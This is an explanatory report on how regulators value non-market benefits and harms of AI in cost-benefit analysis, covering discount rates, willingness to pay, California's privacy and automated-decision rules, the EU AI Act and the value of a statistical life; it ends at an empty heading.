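# Valuing the non-market benefits and harms of AI in regulatory cost-benefit analysis

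## How regulators weigh things that have no price

Governments in many countries estimate the costs and benefits of a proposed rule before they adopt it. The estimates go in a regulatory impact analysis (RIA), which British and EU officials usually call an impact assessment. If a ministry wants factories to fit filters, an analyst can find out what the filters cost. But the filters are meant to bring cleaner air and fewer early deaths, which have no market price. Economists call such gains and losses non-market effects, and have spent several decades working out how to monetise them, or express them in money, so that analysts can include them in the same calculation as the cost of the filters.

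Many effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have no market price. People use it to save hours of work and catch illnesses early. They also use it to produce misleading articles, collect personal details and make decisions about others without explaining them. A government that weighs the costs and benefits of an AI rule has to put values on some of these effects, or decide what to do without those values.

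### One analysis from start to finish

The steps of regulatory cost-benefit analysis differ little from country to country. The US steps appear in *Circular No. A-4* (2023), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal agencies' rules. The analyst explains why a rule is needed, defines a baseline, identifies alternatives, assesses the benefits and costs of each, and summarises the result. OMB has since withdrawn this edition, but the 2003 edition now back in force has the same basic steps.

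A hypothetical case illustrates the steps. Each year 250,000 people fill in a long form to renew a fishing licence. The government is considering a rule that would require licensing offices to send out the form already filled in. The rule is needed because the offices would pay for the change while the anglers saved the time, so most offices have not made it.

The baseline is the world as it would be without the rule, which may differ from the world today. In this example, some offices have already started to change and will handle 50,000 renewals a year with or without the rule, so the rule would affect only the other 200,000 people. Counting all 250,000 would overstate the rule's benefit by a quarter. Alternatives to the rule might include a shorter form or a requirement that covers only online renewals.

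Next the analyst predicts the effect on each person and attaches a unit value to it. Say a trial shows that the new form saves half an hour, and that an hour is worth $12. The basic formula for nearly every benefit in an RIA is then

people affected × change per person × value per unit

which gives 200,000 × 0.5 hours × $12, or $1.2 million a year. The offices must spend $7.5 million on software at the start and $200,000 a year to run it, so the rule brings a net $1.0 million in each later year. The analyst follows it for ten years, the period that analysts use for regulations under HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), the British government's manual of appraisal.

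Analysts discount future savings by dividing a sum that arrives in year *t* by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. At 3%, the ten years of savings are worth $8.53 million today and the rule has a net benefit of about $1.0 million. At 7%, with nothing else changed, they are worth $7.02 million and the rule has a net cost of nearly $0.5 million.

The offices must use people's tax records to fill in the form, and some anglers will dislike that. Nobody in the example has measured how much, so the analyst describes the dislike in words beside the total instead of including it. If it averaged about sixty cents per person per year, it would cancel the whole gain at 3%.

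The agency compares its alternatives by net benefit, which is benefits minus costs. OMB warned agencies against using the ratio of benefits to costs instead, for two reasons. First, the option with the higher ratio can have the smaller net benefit. An option that costs $1 million and brings $3 million in benefits has a ratio of 3 and a net benefit of $2 million, while one that costs $10 million and brings $15 million has a ratio of 1.5 and a net benefit of $5 million. Second, the ratio depends on whether the analyst subtracts a harm from the benefits or adds it to the costs. If a rule has benefits of $10 million, compliance costs of $4 million and a privacy loss worth $1 million, the ratio is 2.25 by the first method and 2 by the second, but the net benefit is $5 million either way.

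### Where discount rates come from

The discount rate can decide the result of an analysis. Economists give two reasons for discounting: people generally want good things sooner, and people in future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will mean less to them. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, breaks Britain's long-standing rate of 3.5% into these parts. Impatience accounts for 1.5%, and the rest is expected growth of 2% multiplied by 1.0, which measures how fast extra money loses value as incomes rise. HM Treasury drops the second part for effects on life and health because it holds that a year of life is worth no less to a richer person, so its February 2026 manual sets a rate of 1.5% for them.

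American officials have instead based their discount rates on market returns. The 2003 circular uses 7%, roughly the return on private capital, and 3%, roughly what savers earn. Over ten years the choice between them decides close cases, as it did with the fishing licences. Over thirty years it matters more than almost everything else. A $1,000 benefit in thirty years is worth $412 today at 3% and $131 at 7%.

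### What a unit value measures

In welfare economics, a thing is worth what people would give up for it. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to get an improvement or avoid a harm. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least they would accept as compensation for losing something or putting up with a harm. A woman whose neighbour plans an all-night car wash might pay at most $400 to stop it, because that is all she can spare, but want at least $2,000 to live beside it.

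A person's income limits her willingness to pay to avoid a harm (WTP) but not her willingness to accept compensation for it (WTA), which explains some of the gap between the two. In theory, the rest of the gap should be small when the stakes are modest and close substitutes exist. But experiments keep finding wide gaps even for minor items, and the usual explanation is that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. The gap is wider still for things without good substitutes. Before measuring a harm such as noise, the analyst therefore has to decide whether people already have a right to quiet, which is partly a legal and partly a moral question. If they do, WTA is the proper measure of the harm. Agencies mostly use WTP, which is easier to measure, and this tends to make harms look smaller.

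Consumer surplus is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Three visitors to a museum would pay up to $20, $12 and $5 for a ticket. If entry is free, the museum earns nothing and the surplus is $37. If a ticket costs $5, the museum earns $15 and the surplus is $22. Sales figures leave out this surplus because the price reflects only what the least keen buyer was willing to pay.

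Where no price exists, economists look for evidence of WTP or WTA in two places. The first is people's real choices, a method called revealed preference. HM Treasury's examples are house prices, which rise with the amount of green space nearby, and the time and money people spend to reach a free park. Economists also use the extra pay in dangerous jobs to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the total that many people would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. The method depends on people knowing what they are choosing. If workers underestimate a danger, they will ask for too little extra pay, and the estimated value will be too low.

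Stated preference methods use surveys to ask people what they would pay for something. Researchers can use them to value anything they can describe, including things that do not exist yet. But answers to hypothetical questions are often biased or inconsistent, and HM Treasury allows these methods only where analysts lack robust evidence from behaviour. This is awkward for a new technology, because people have had little time to show through their behaviour how they value it. Analysts can therefore get survey evidence soonest, even though they are supposed to trust it least.

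New surveys are also slow to arrange. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, complains that American agencies need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act before they question the public. Analysts therefore often fall back on benefit transfer, which means applying a value estimated in one setting to another. For example, they might use the value of an hour saved on a motorway for an hour saved at a desk, though whether the two are worth the same is a matter of judgement.

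The welfare case for pricing non-market effects is that a regulator who refuses to price an effect still trades it against others, but without showing at what rate. Pricing puts effects in a common unit, bases their values on the preferences of the people affected instead of officials, and makes the effects harder to overlook. If the total is positive, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Critics answer that this compensation is usually only hypothetical. They add that WTP rises with income, so counting every dollar equally gives more weight to the preferences of the rich. Their deeper objection is that some things, such as a person's life or her right to an explanation, cannot properly be traded, so pricing them misdescribes them. An agency can partly address the income objection by reporting who gains and who loses. The method itself offers no remedy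 for the deeper objection, and official guidance responds only by allowing some effects to be described in words instead of priced.

### The rules in force

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires US agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of their most important rules, broadly those with an effect of $100 million or more a year. Agencies may issue a rule only after a reasoned determination that "the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". "Justify" is a looser word than "exceed", and agencies must also weigh effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". If a statute sets a different test, the statute prevails.

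OMB explains how to do the analysis in Circular A-4, which has changed twice in three years. In November 2023 OMB replaced the 2003 edition, which had been in force for two decades, with a longer one. The new edition cut the main discount rate to 2%, gave agencies more scope to consider effects outside the country, and let them give extra weight to gains and losses of poorer people. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), it was to cover proposed rules from March 2024 and most final rules from January 2025. President Trump ordered its withdrawal on 31 January 2025, and OMB carried out the order in a memorandum of 12 February, so the 2023 edition was in force for most final rules for about six weeks.

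So the 2003 edition governs again, and OMB's published memoranda up to late June 2026 include no further change to it. Analysts again use discount rates of 3% and 7%. They also focus on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately, as noted by Cordes, an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB. This matters for AI because a rule on a model with users everywhere will have much of its effect on foreigners. Cordes thinks the 2003 text is still useful but would have liked a broader one. He also had doubts about the 2023 discount rate and preferred something like 3%, with a range from 2% to 4 or 5%.

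Two other changes in 2025 affect AI rules. Under Executive Order 14192, agencies must name ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and must keep the total cost of new rules below zero. This limit applies only to costs, so a large benefit does not relax it. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains what Executive Order 12866 now requires of independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices.

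Agencies still write full analyses. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), published in October for oil and gas wells, opens with the baseline and a summary of benefits and costs before it turns to the industry, demand and supply. But practice has been uneven since well before anyone tried to regulate AI. Robinson, who has written such analyses and guidance on them for some forty years, points out that many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates, and some contain no figures for benefits at all.

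Britain's current manual is the Green Book, which HM Treasury rewrote in February 2026. Officials should use it for regulations as well as spending. Analysts start from market prices and use other methods where prices are missing or misleading. They should monetise an effect if they can, count it in another unit if they cannot, and describe it in words as a last resort, putting most effort into the effects likely to distinguish the options. Ministers then make a balanced judgement of value for money that formally includes the unpriced effects. In autumn 2026 the government lowered the headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026) and promised to review it every five years.

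The European Commission follows its 2021 Better Regulation Guidelines and an accompanying toolbox of methods, which recommends a discount rate of 3%. Its officials prepare an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects, and an internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the draft. The assessment covers the Commission's proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states may change substantially before they pass it.

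### What AI puts on the scales

The most obvious benefit is saved time. An employer's accounts may show the time a clerk saves by using an AI tool to write a report, but no wage or account reflects the evening a parent frees up by using the same tool for a tax return at home. Lower risk is another benefit. A buyer may pay extra for a car that avoids crashes, but the price doesn't include what that safety is worth to pedestrians the car avoids hitting. Many AI tools are also free, so all of their value to users is consumer surplus.

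Market prices leave out the harms for much the same reasons. Someone who publishes a false article written with AI misleads readers who may never have used the tool, and neither the publisher nor the vendor compensates them. Economists call such a cost to bystanders an externality. A more familiar example is pollution from the power stations that supply data centres, which makes neighbours ill and kills some of them early. The price of electricity covers little of this harm unless the law makes the generator pay. Privacy is hard to price for a different reason. People hand over their data as a condition of using a service, seldom with a clear idea of where it goes, so their consent is poor evidence of what the data is worth to them. As for control, when a loan or benefit claim depends on a model's output, the model's customer is usually the bank or welfare office rather than the applicant,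 so the price reflects what the model is worth to the institution.

Governments are much better equipped to value some of these effects than others. They have valued travel time and the risk of death for decades, because they build roads and regulate poisons, so an analyst can at least ask whether those values apply to AI. The list of effects for which HM Treasury offers guidance includes transport, crime, health, national security, climate and fraud, but not privacy, the quality of information, or a person's control over decisions about her own life.

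## What official analyses of AI rules have counted and left out

The lack of standard values for privacy and control became a practical problem in 2024, when the California Privacy Protection Agency drafted new rules under the state's consumer privacy law. The rules would make many businesses commission annual cybersecurity audits and assess the privacy risks of certain projects before starting them. A business that used software to make significant decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending or housing, would also have to tell them beforehand, explain on request how it had used the software in their case and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

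### California's costs and benefits

California requires a full impact assessment for any rule with an economic effect above $50 million a year. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated for the agency that the rules would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, mostly in staff time. The audits made up about $2.0 billion of this, the automated-decision rules $835 million, updates to older privacy rules $369 million and the risk assessments $207 million. After the first year, the automated-decision rules would cost $125 million to $250 million a year.

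The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) projects that yearly benefits will overtake costs in 2028. In 2027, businesses pay $3.5 billion and the benefits are $1.5 billion. In 2028, costs fall to $900 million and benefits rise to $2.2 billion. By 2030, costs are $800 million and benefits are $5.1 billion.

All of these benefits are losses from cybercrime that Behnke and colleagues credit the audits and risk assessments with preventing. Such losses, like the sum a company wires to a fraudster, are already measured in money. The economists put no value on any non-market effect. For the automated-decision rules, they said this was because no data existed, and added that people's ability to manage the use of their personal information is a fairly new feature of the economy, with few methods for valuing it.

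Instead they described the benefits over several pages. People would know when software was judging them and could refuse. Employers would check hiring tools for discrimination, which might improve the health of people who would otherwise have suffered it. Shoppers could avoid prices tailored to their profiles. Victims of data theft would be spared fear and stress.

The items on this list differ in quality, so its length is a misleading measure of the missing benefits. One item is the time that people would save when they ask a company to correct or delete their data. It is odd that the assessment gives no figure for this time, since it prices the hours of company staff. Another item is the extra work for cybersecurity experts, but the fees they earn are the same money that companies pay in audit costs.

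### How cybercrime came to be worth $66 billion

The cybercrime estimate for each year is a single multiplication:

reported losses × 5 × 12.6%

The reported losses come from internet crime complaints to the FBI. Behnke and colleagues projected that California's reported losses from seven types of crime would grow from $2.4 billion in 2027 to $105.2 billion in 2036. They multiplied these figures by five because the FBI had found that only about 20% of one ransomware gang's victims reported the attack. They assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the total. For 2036 this gives $105.2 billion × 5 × 0.126, or $66.3 billion in prevented losses.

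Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, reviewed the assessment for the California Chamber of Commerce and found an error in the projection. The assessment's economists had calculated a yearly growth rate by dividing the total percentage increase by the number of years, and then compounded that rate, which overstates growth. For example, if losses rise from $100 to $800 in seven years, the increase is 700%, which this method converts to 100% a year. Compounded for seven years, that rate would turn $100 into $12,800. The correct rate is about 35%.

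The effect on the real data was large. Reported losses from business email compromise, in which criminals use a company's email account to redirect payments, grew about 4.6-fold between 2016 and 2023. The assessment's rate of 44.8% a year would have produced a 13-fold rise over the same period. With compound rates throughout, Genest and Williams put reported losses in 2036 at $9.2 billion instead of $105.2 billion, and the benefit of the rules at $6.7 billion instead of $66.3 billion. (The formula above gives $5.8 billion on their own baseline, but the difference hardly matters.)

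They also made the simpler objection that the baseline leaves out the precautions companies would take on their own. If only a fifth of losses are reported, then under the original projection Californian businesses would lose more than $500 billion in 2036, about as much as the state's whole business and professional services sector now produces. Companies facing losses on that scale would protect themselves without being told to.

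The state's own reviewers did not raise either point. In a September 2024 letter, the California Department of Finance (2024) generally agreed with the method. It questioned the wider economic results, such as a forecast that investment across the state would be nearly 36% higher by 2036, and revenue percentages that implied California was collecting roughly $2 trillion in taxes. Behnke and colleagues attributed the rebound in investment to savings from reduced cybercrime. The department had therefore noticed an effect of the inflated projection without tracing it to its cause.

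With the growth rate corrected, the benefit in 2036 is $5.8 billion, still several times the yearly cost of about $800 million that the agency expected by 2030. Genest and Williams also doubt the fivefold scaling, because ransomware made up only 1% of the losses in 2023 and unreported crimes are probably smaller. Without the scaling, the benefit falls to about $1.2 billion, which leaves little margin over the cost.

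The result then depends on the 12.6%, which has the weakest support of the three numbers. It comes from an IBM survey, which found that data breaches cost 12.6% more than average at firms with poor regulatory compliance. Those firms may differ from others in many ways besides compliance. The survey also measured the cost of each breach, but the assessment applied the figure to all losses from seven kinds of crime. The rules may well reduce crime, but nobody has shown by how much. Genest and Williams looked for studies linking audits like these to fewer successful attacks and found none, and one study in the assessment's own bibliography had looked for that link and found no evidence of it.

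### The costs that critics missed

The analysis also left some costs to businesses unquantified, mostly from the automated-decision rules. The $835 million covered adding notices and opt-out links to websites. Genest and Williams pointed out that companies must then receive the requests, run a manual process for every decision they have automated, and answer questions about how a result was reached. If the people who opt out differ from those who stay, the software may also become less accurate for everyone else.

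The memo puts the most weight on innovation. Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI could raise world output by 7%, which for California would mean about $400 billion a year by 2036. According to the memo, the loss would run to tens of billions if the rules stifled even a small fraction of that. But it gives no evidence for the size of the fraction. A loss of 5% of the gain would be $20 billion a year, while a loss of 0.1% would be $400 million. Output is also a poor measure of welfare, since it includes the resources spent to produce it. The complaint that the assessment ignored innovation is a little unfair, because the assessment has a section on the subject, though it is less than a page long.

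Two other criticisms are harder to dismiss. One is that the analysis left out businesses outside California that sell to Californians. These businesses would bear the full cost of compliance, and some might leave the market, which would give residents less choice and higher prices. In *FSOR Appendix B*, the California Privacy Protection Agency told a later commenter that state law requires it to assess only effects on Californian businesses, which it takes to mean firms with a physical presence in the state. That is a legal reason for the omission, but it does not reduce the cost to consumers.

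The economists used different baselines for the costs and benefits of risk assessments. They attributed most of the losses from abandoned projects to existing law, which they said already required such protections, but they credited the new rules with a large cut in crime. If firms were already doing what the rules require, both the costs and the benefits should be small.

Genest and Williams also worried about medical research. A company that has to weigh a project's benefits against its privacy risks may find it easy to quantify the small risk of a data breach but very hard to quantify the value of a possible new drug. Privacy advocates could make a similar criticism of the assessment itself, which quantifies the costs of automated-decision notices but not their benefits.

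### A narrower rule with larger benefits

The agency narrowed the rules in May 2025 after heavy criticism. The automated-decision part applied only where software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision. The National Law Review (2025) reported that the changes were projected to save businesses about $2.25 billion, or 64%, in the first year.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lowered estimated ten-year costs from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The agency now expected the automated-decision rules to cover 10% of businesses, or 5,233 firms, an estimate based on its own knowledge and expertise. These rules would cost $448 million over ten years, compared with $2 billion to $3 billion on the 2024 figures.

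Meanwhile, the estimated ten-year benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though the agency had weakened the rules and phased in the audits more slowly. The agency explained that the benefits would keep growing once the audits were fully in place. Most of the increase came from moving the ten-year period from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037, which dropped a year worth $1.5 billion and added one worth $111 billion. If the rules reduce losses by 12.6%, savings of $111 billion imply that California would otherwise lose about $880 billion in 2037. The agency evidently had not adopted the correction to the growth rate.

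The agency did correct the baseline for the audits. Because existing law requires reasonable security, it concluded that every business was already using a recognised cybersecurity framework, and it lowered the estimated hours for an audit. It did not lower the estimated benefits to match, although firms that already follow such a framework have less crime left to prevent.

The figures do not include the effects of narrowing the rules on people subject to automated decisions. The earlier draft would have required businesses to notify people after an adverse decision and let them opt out of profiling for advertising. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed both requirements, and the automated-decision rules no longer cover software if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. Commenters warned that employees might rubber-stamp the software's output, and that people who never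 learn how a decision was made cannot challenge it. The agency answered that it wanted to simplify implementation for businesses and that the rules still offered the strongest privacy protection in the country. Because the notices had never been given a money value, removing them appeared only as a saving. The figures also omit any gain to consumers from useful software that businesses would have withdrawn under the earlier draft.

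The agency's formal summary of the final rules, California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, sets them against two alternatives:

| Option | Ten-year benefits | Ten-year costs |
|---|---|---|
| Final rules | $282 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Less stringent alternative | $60.1 billion | $7.8 billion |
| More stringent alternative | $186 billion | $19.6 billion |

The less stringent option costs more than the final rules, and the more stringent one has smaller benefits. This is most likely because the agency updated the first row and left the other two as they were in 2024. The comparison therefore does not help in choosing between the options.

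The cybercrime savings in the $282 billion benefit estimate have nothing to do with the automated-decision rules, so the nearly sixty-to-one ratio of that estimate to the $4.8 billion cost does not show that regulating automated decisions pays for itself. On the measured figures alone, the agency would have done better to drop those rules and save $448 million, a little over a dollar per Californian per year. It is reasonable to ask whether the right to an explanation is worth that much, but the agency did not put the question that way. It wrote only that the unquantified benefits were "much more significant" than the unquantified costs. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, called the final economic analysis "paper-thin". That criticism is fair on the evidence for the benefits, though CalChamber's own consultants had no figure for consumers' gains either.

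### Paperwork and patients in American health software

The US government certifies software for electronic health records. In 2024 a federal rule, HTI-1, required developers of certified software to supply "model cards" with predictive tools, such as a program that flags patients at risk of sepsis. The cards show doctors what data a tool was trained on, how well it performed in tests and which patients it suits.

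An analyst can easily estimate the cost of such a rule by multiplying the hours needed to prepare the cards by the wages of the people who prepare them. Estimating the benefit to patients requires data on whether doctors read the cards, whether the cards change how much they trust the tool, whether they then treat patients differently, and whether those patients do better. If data on any of these steps is missing, the analyst can't estimate the benefit, even if every step happens.

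In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to remove the model-card requirement as part of HTI-5, a wider reduction in its certification rules. HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) describes the package as a way to cut administrative burdens and duplicative requirements. Comments were invited until 27 February 2026. HHS argued that developers would have more time to support doctors and nurses, new firms would find it easier to enter the market, and doctors could concentrate on chronic disease. The department thus claimed that patients would gain from fewer requirements, while supporters of model cards claim that patients gain from better information. Both claims depend on how doctors would use the time or the cards.

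Repeal also changes the baseline. If a developer spent $300,000 creating its model cards and spends $50,000 a year updating them, an analysis of the repeal can count the $50,000 as a yearly saving but not the $300,000, which has already been spent. Using the original compliance estimate as the saving from repeal would therefore overstate it. HHS cited the 2025 executive order that caps the total cost of new rules. Under that cap, a saving in developers' hours counts, but a loss of information to doctors does not.

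### Europe's AI Act and its simplification

The European Commission faced the same imbalance when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. In its impact assessment, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It also estimated that organisations using such a system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. It described the benefits to safety and fundamental rights only in words. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board had rejected an earlier draft of the assessment before approving a revised one.

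The public dispute was nearly all about costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated in 2021 that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had helped prepare the Commission's estimates, replied that this calculation applied the compliance cost of a high-risk system to AI spending in general and assumed that companies did none of the required work already. Both objections are convincing. But a better cost estimate could not show whether the Act was worthwhile, because nobody had put a comparable figure on the harm it would prevent.

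In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify its digital laws that would, among other things, postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. It claimed the whole package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, and said that simpler rules would help European firms without lowering standards of protection. Civil society groups called the package a serious rollback of digital rights and objected that the Commission had proposed it without a full impact assessment. The savings figure does not resolve this disagreement, because it covers administrative costs and the critics are concerned about people who would go longer without protection.

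In 2023 the consultancy Frontier Economics gathered evidence for the British government on the effects of AI regulation, including harms and benefits to consumers. It discussed these in a qualitative section, so they too were left out of the calculations.

### Where the gaps fall

The table lists the main effects that these analyses did not value in money. Omitting a rule's benefits makes the rule look worse than it is and makes repealing or delaying it look better. Omitting its costs does the opposite.

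| Effect without a money value | Where | What the omission does |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, explanation and a way to refuse automated decisions | California | Makes the rules look worse |
| Time that consumers save when using their privacy rights | California | Makes the rules look worse |
| Handling opt-outs and running manual alternatives | California | Makes the rules look better |
| Useful AI that firms delay or abandon | California | Makes the rules look better |
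| Higher prices and less choice if outside firms leave | California | Makes the rules look better |
| Doctors' loss of information about predictive tools | US cap on regulatory costs | Makes repeal look better |
| Protection of safety and fundamental rights | EU AI Act, 2021 | Makes the Act look worse |
| Longer wait for those protections | EU Digital Omnibus | Makes delay look better |
| Consumer harms and benefits | UK evidence, 2023 | Could go either way |

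## The value of a statistical life

No agency had a standard value for most of the effects in that table. Governments do have one for the risk of death, which they call the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the cut:

VSL = WTP ÷ change in risk

Suppose a city of 100,000 people could rebuild its most dangerous road junctions, lowering each resident's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, and each resident would pay up to $141 for that reduction. The value of a statistical life is then $141 divided by 1/100,000, or $14.1 million. This is also the most the residents would together pay to prevent one expected death. Economists call the life "statistical" because nobody can tell whose death would be prevented.

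### What the number does not mean

The VSL reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not what a government thinks a person is worth or would spend to save someone from certain death. Robinson, Baxter and Raich (2021), in *Updating Value per Statistical Life (VSL) Estimates for Inflation*, warn analysts at HHS, the US health department, about this misreading. A resident's willingness to pay $141 for slightly safer junctions does not imply a willingness to die for $14.1 million. HM Treasury, which prefers the term "value of a prevented fatality", tells analysts not to use it in emergencies or rescues, when the person in danger is identifiable.

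The value of a statistical life is also not a measure of earnings. In the 1960s and 1970s, American analysts valued a death by the victim's lost income, and an early British estimate subtracted what the victim would have consumed. Under the British method, the death of a pensioner who produces nothing counts as a saving. Economists turned to willingness to pay partly because people value their own and their families' lives for more than the income.

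The VSL is roughly constant only for small changes in risk. At a VSL of $14.1 million, cutting a person's annual risk of death by 1 in 100 would be worth $141,000 a year to them, which is more than most people earn. *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2013), whose method the US transport department still follows, therefore assumes a constant VSL only while the payment is a small part of income. Multiplying the VSL by the deaths in a global catastrophe would apply it far outside that range.

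### Extra pay for dangerous work

Most American estimates come from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Economists measure it with a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors on one outcome. A simple version for worker *i* is

ln(*w*ᵢ) = *a* + *b* × *p*ᵢ + *c* × *q*ᵢ + *d* × *X*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

where *w* is yearly pay, *p* is the number of deaths per 100,000 workers a year in that kind of job, and *q* is the rate of non-fatal injuries. *X* stands for other things that affect pay, such as schooling, experience and region, and *e* for whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The analyst wants *b*, which is roughly the proportion by which pay rises when the job kills one more worker in 100,000 and everything else stays the same. Then

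VSL = *b* × average yearly pay × 100,000

If *b* is 0.002 and pay averages $60,000, workers receive an extra $120 a year for an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death, so the VSL is $12 million.

In this example the $12 million comes from a 0.2 per cent difference in pay, so an error of $60 a year would raise or lower the VSL by half. Dangerous jobs are often also dirty, noisy or done at night, and if the analyst has no data on noise, some of the pay for noise ends up in *b* and raises the VSL. People with more earning power may take some of their advantage as safety instead of money, which makes dangerous work look worse paid and lowers the VSL.

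Two improvements in the data have reduced these problems. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts every death at work in its Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, rather than relying on a sample, and sorts the deaths by both industry and occupation. With industry data alone, an analyst would assign an accountant at a mining company the same risk as a miner. Some researchers also follow the same workers over several years and compare each one's pay before and after changing jobs, so that differences between people in skill or willingness to take risks matter less.

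Economists have tried the same approach with consumer goods, but buying a bicycle helmet for $40 shows only that the buyer thinks it is worth at least $40. Trottenberg and Rivkin consider car purchases better evidence because buyers can choose among safety features at several prices.

### Asking people directly

Stated preference surveys can cover any kind of death, and the researcher can make sure that respondents know the odds, which no employer does for workers. But people handle tiny probabilities badly. Someone who would pay $100 to cut a risk by 1 in 100,000 should pay about $200 to cut it by 2 in 100,000. If she offers only $110 for the larger cut, her first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and her second implies $5.5 million. According to Trottenberg and Rivkin, surveys have repeatedly failed this test.

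Surveys can avoid asking about probabilities as small as 1 in 100,000 by splitting the question in two. In outline, the British survey by Carthy and colleagues (1999) asked people what a quick, complete cure for a non-fatal injury was worth to them, and then what risk of death they would accept in a treatment that might cure it. If someone values avoiding the injury at £5,000 and would accept a 1 in 200 chance of dying to avoid it, the implied VSL is £1 million. But errors in the two answers multiply, and the choice about treatment is still hypothetical.

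### From many studies to one official number

Agencies also use judgement when they pool studies. For the transport department's 2013 figure, Trottenberg and Rivkin followed the unanimous advice of five economists to use recent wage studies based on the census of deaths. They found fifteen. Three gave no overall estimate for the population, one measured risk by occupation alone, and two gave estimates that Trottenberg and Rivkin called implausibly high, at $21.65 million and $36.17 million. The remaining nine averaged $9.14 million in 2012 dollars, which they rounded to $9.1 million. Including the two high estimates would have raised the average to $12.7 million. There may be good technical reasons to distrust those two papers, but rejecting a result as implausible requires some prior idea of the answer.

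The number then has to keep up with prices and incomes. Robinson and colleagues give the formula as

VSL in year *y* = VSL in year *x* × (prices in *y* ÷ prices in *x*) × (real income in *y* ÷ real income in *x*)^ε

where ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. Both departments set ε at 1.0. With those adjustments, the figure in U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updated in March 2026, is $14.2 million for a base year of 2025.

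*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) sets the health department's central figure at $14.1 million for risks in 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. It starts from a 2016 literature review by Lisa Robinson and James Hammitt, which had a midpoint of $9.0 million in 2013 dollars. The health and transport departments' totals are nearly identical, but they are not independent, because Robinson also sat on the transport department's panel. So did W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University who wrote or co-wrote six of the nine studies in that department's average. The field is small, and the agreement mainly reflects its leading researchers' shared view of which studies are sound.

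An official learns more from the range than from the central value. A rule that costs $100 million and prevents ten deaths a year costs $10 million per death prevented. It easily passes a cost-benefit test if a statistical life is valued at $14.1 million, but fails at $6.6 million. Trottenberg and Rivkin wrote that they had no reliable way to attach probabilities to their range, and told analysts not to imply any probabilities.

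The choice of ε makes a fairly small difference over the usual life of a rule. Estimates for the United States run from about 0.25 to 1.6. Kearsley's central value for 2025 is $14.0 million. If real earnings grow at 1.117% a year, it reaches $15.6 million in 2035 with an elasticity of 1, $14.8 million with 0.5, and $16.4 million with 1.4. The gap would be much wider for an effect fifty years away.

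### Why the British figure is so much lower

Britain has used willingness to pay (WTP) to value both fatal and non-fatal road casualties since 1993. According to the UK government's *A valuation of road accidents and casualties in Great Britain*, officials add the human cost (pain, grief and suffering), lost economic output, and medical costs. For deaths, they count only net output, which is what the victim would have produced minus what she would have consumed, because her WTP for safety already covers her future consumption.

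The total was £1.83 million in 2016. British prices have risen by a little over a third since then, so it would be roughly £2.5 million today, before any allowance for higher incomes. The Department for Transport publishes the current value in its data book for appraisals. In *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, puts the human cost of a fatal injury at more than £1 million in 2025 prices and adds financial costs to that.

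The British value is about a quarter of the American one. Americans earn more than Britons, but not nearly four times as much, so most of the gap must come from the method. TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* confirms that the human cost in the British value still rests on the survey by Carthy and colleagues, which had 167 respondents. HM Treasury tells officials to prefer evidence from behaviour to evidence from surveys, but it relies on this very small survey for one of its most important values.

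*What is the value of life?*, by Thomas and Waddington, concludes that the figure has no evidential basis and suggests between £16 million and £22 million instead, according to the University of Bristol's *Research review shows that safety is valued too low*. Their criticism of the survey is stronger than their replacement, because even £16 million is well above the American value, which comes from a richer country with far more data. Still, researchers whose work the UK government published agree that the sample was very small and recommend new values from a representative one. The department said in a parliamentary answer that a cross-government group was planning how to act on a 2020 study of the subject, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*.

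### Whether workers know their risks and choose them

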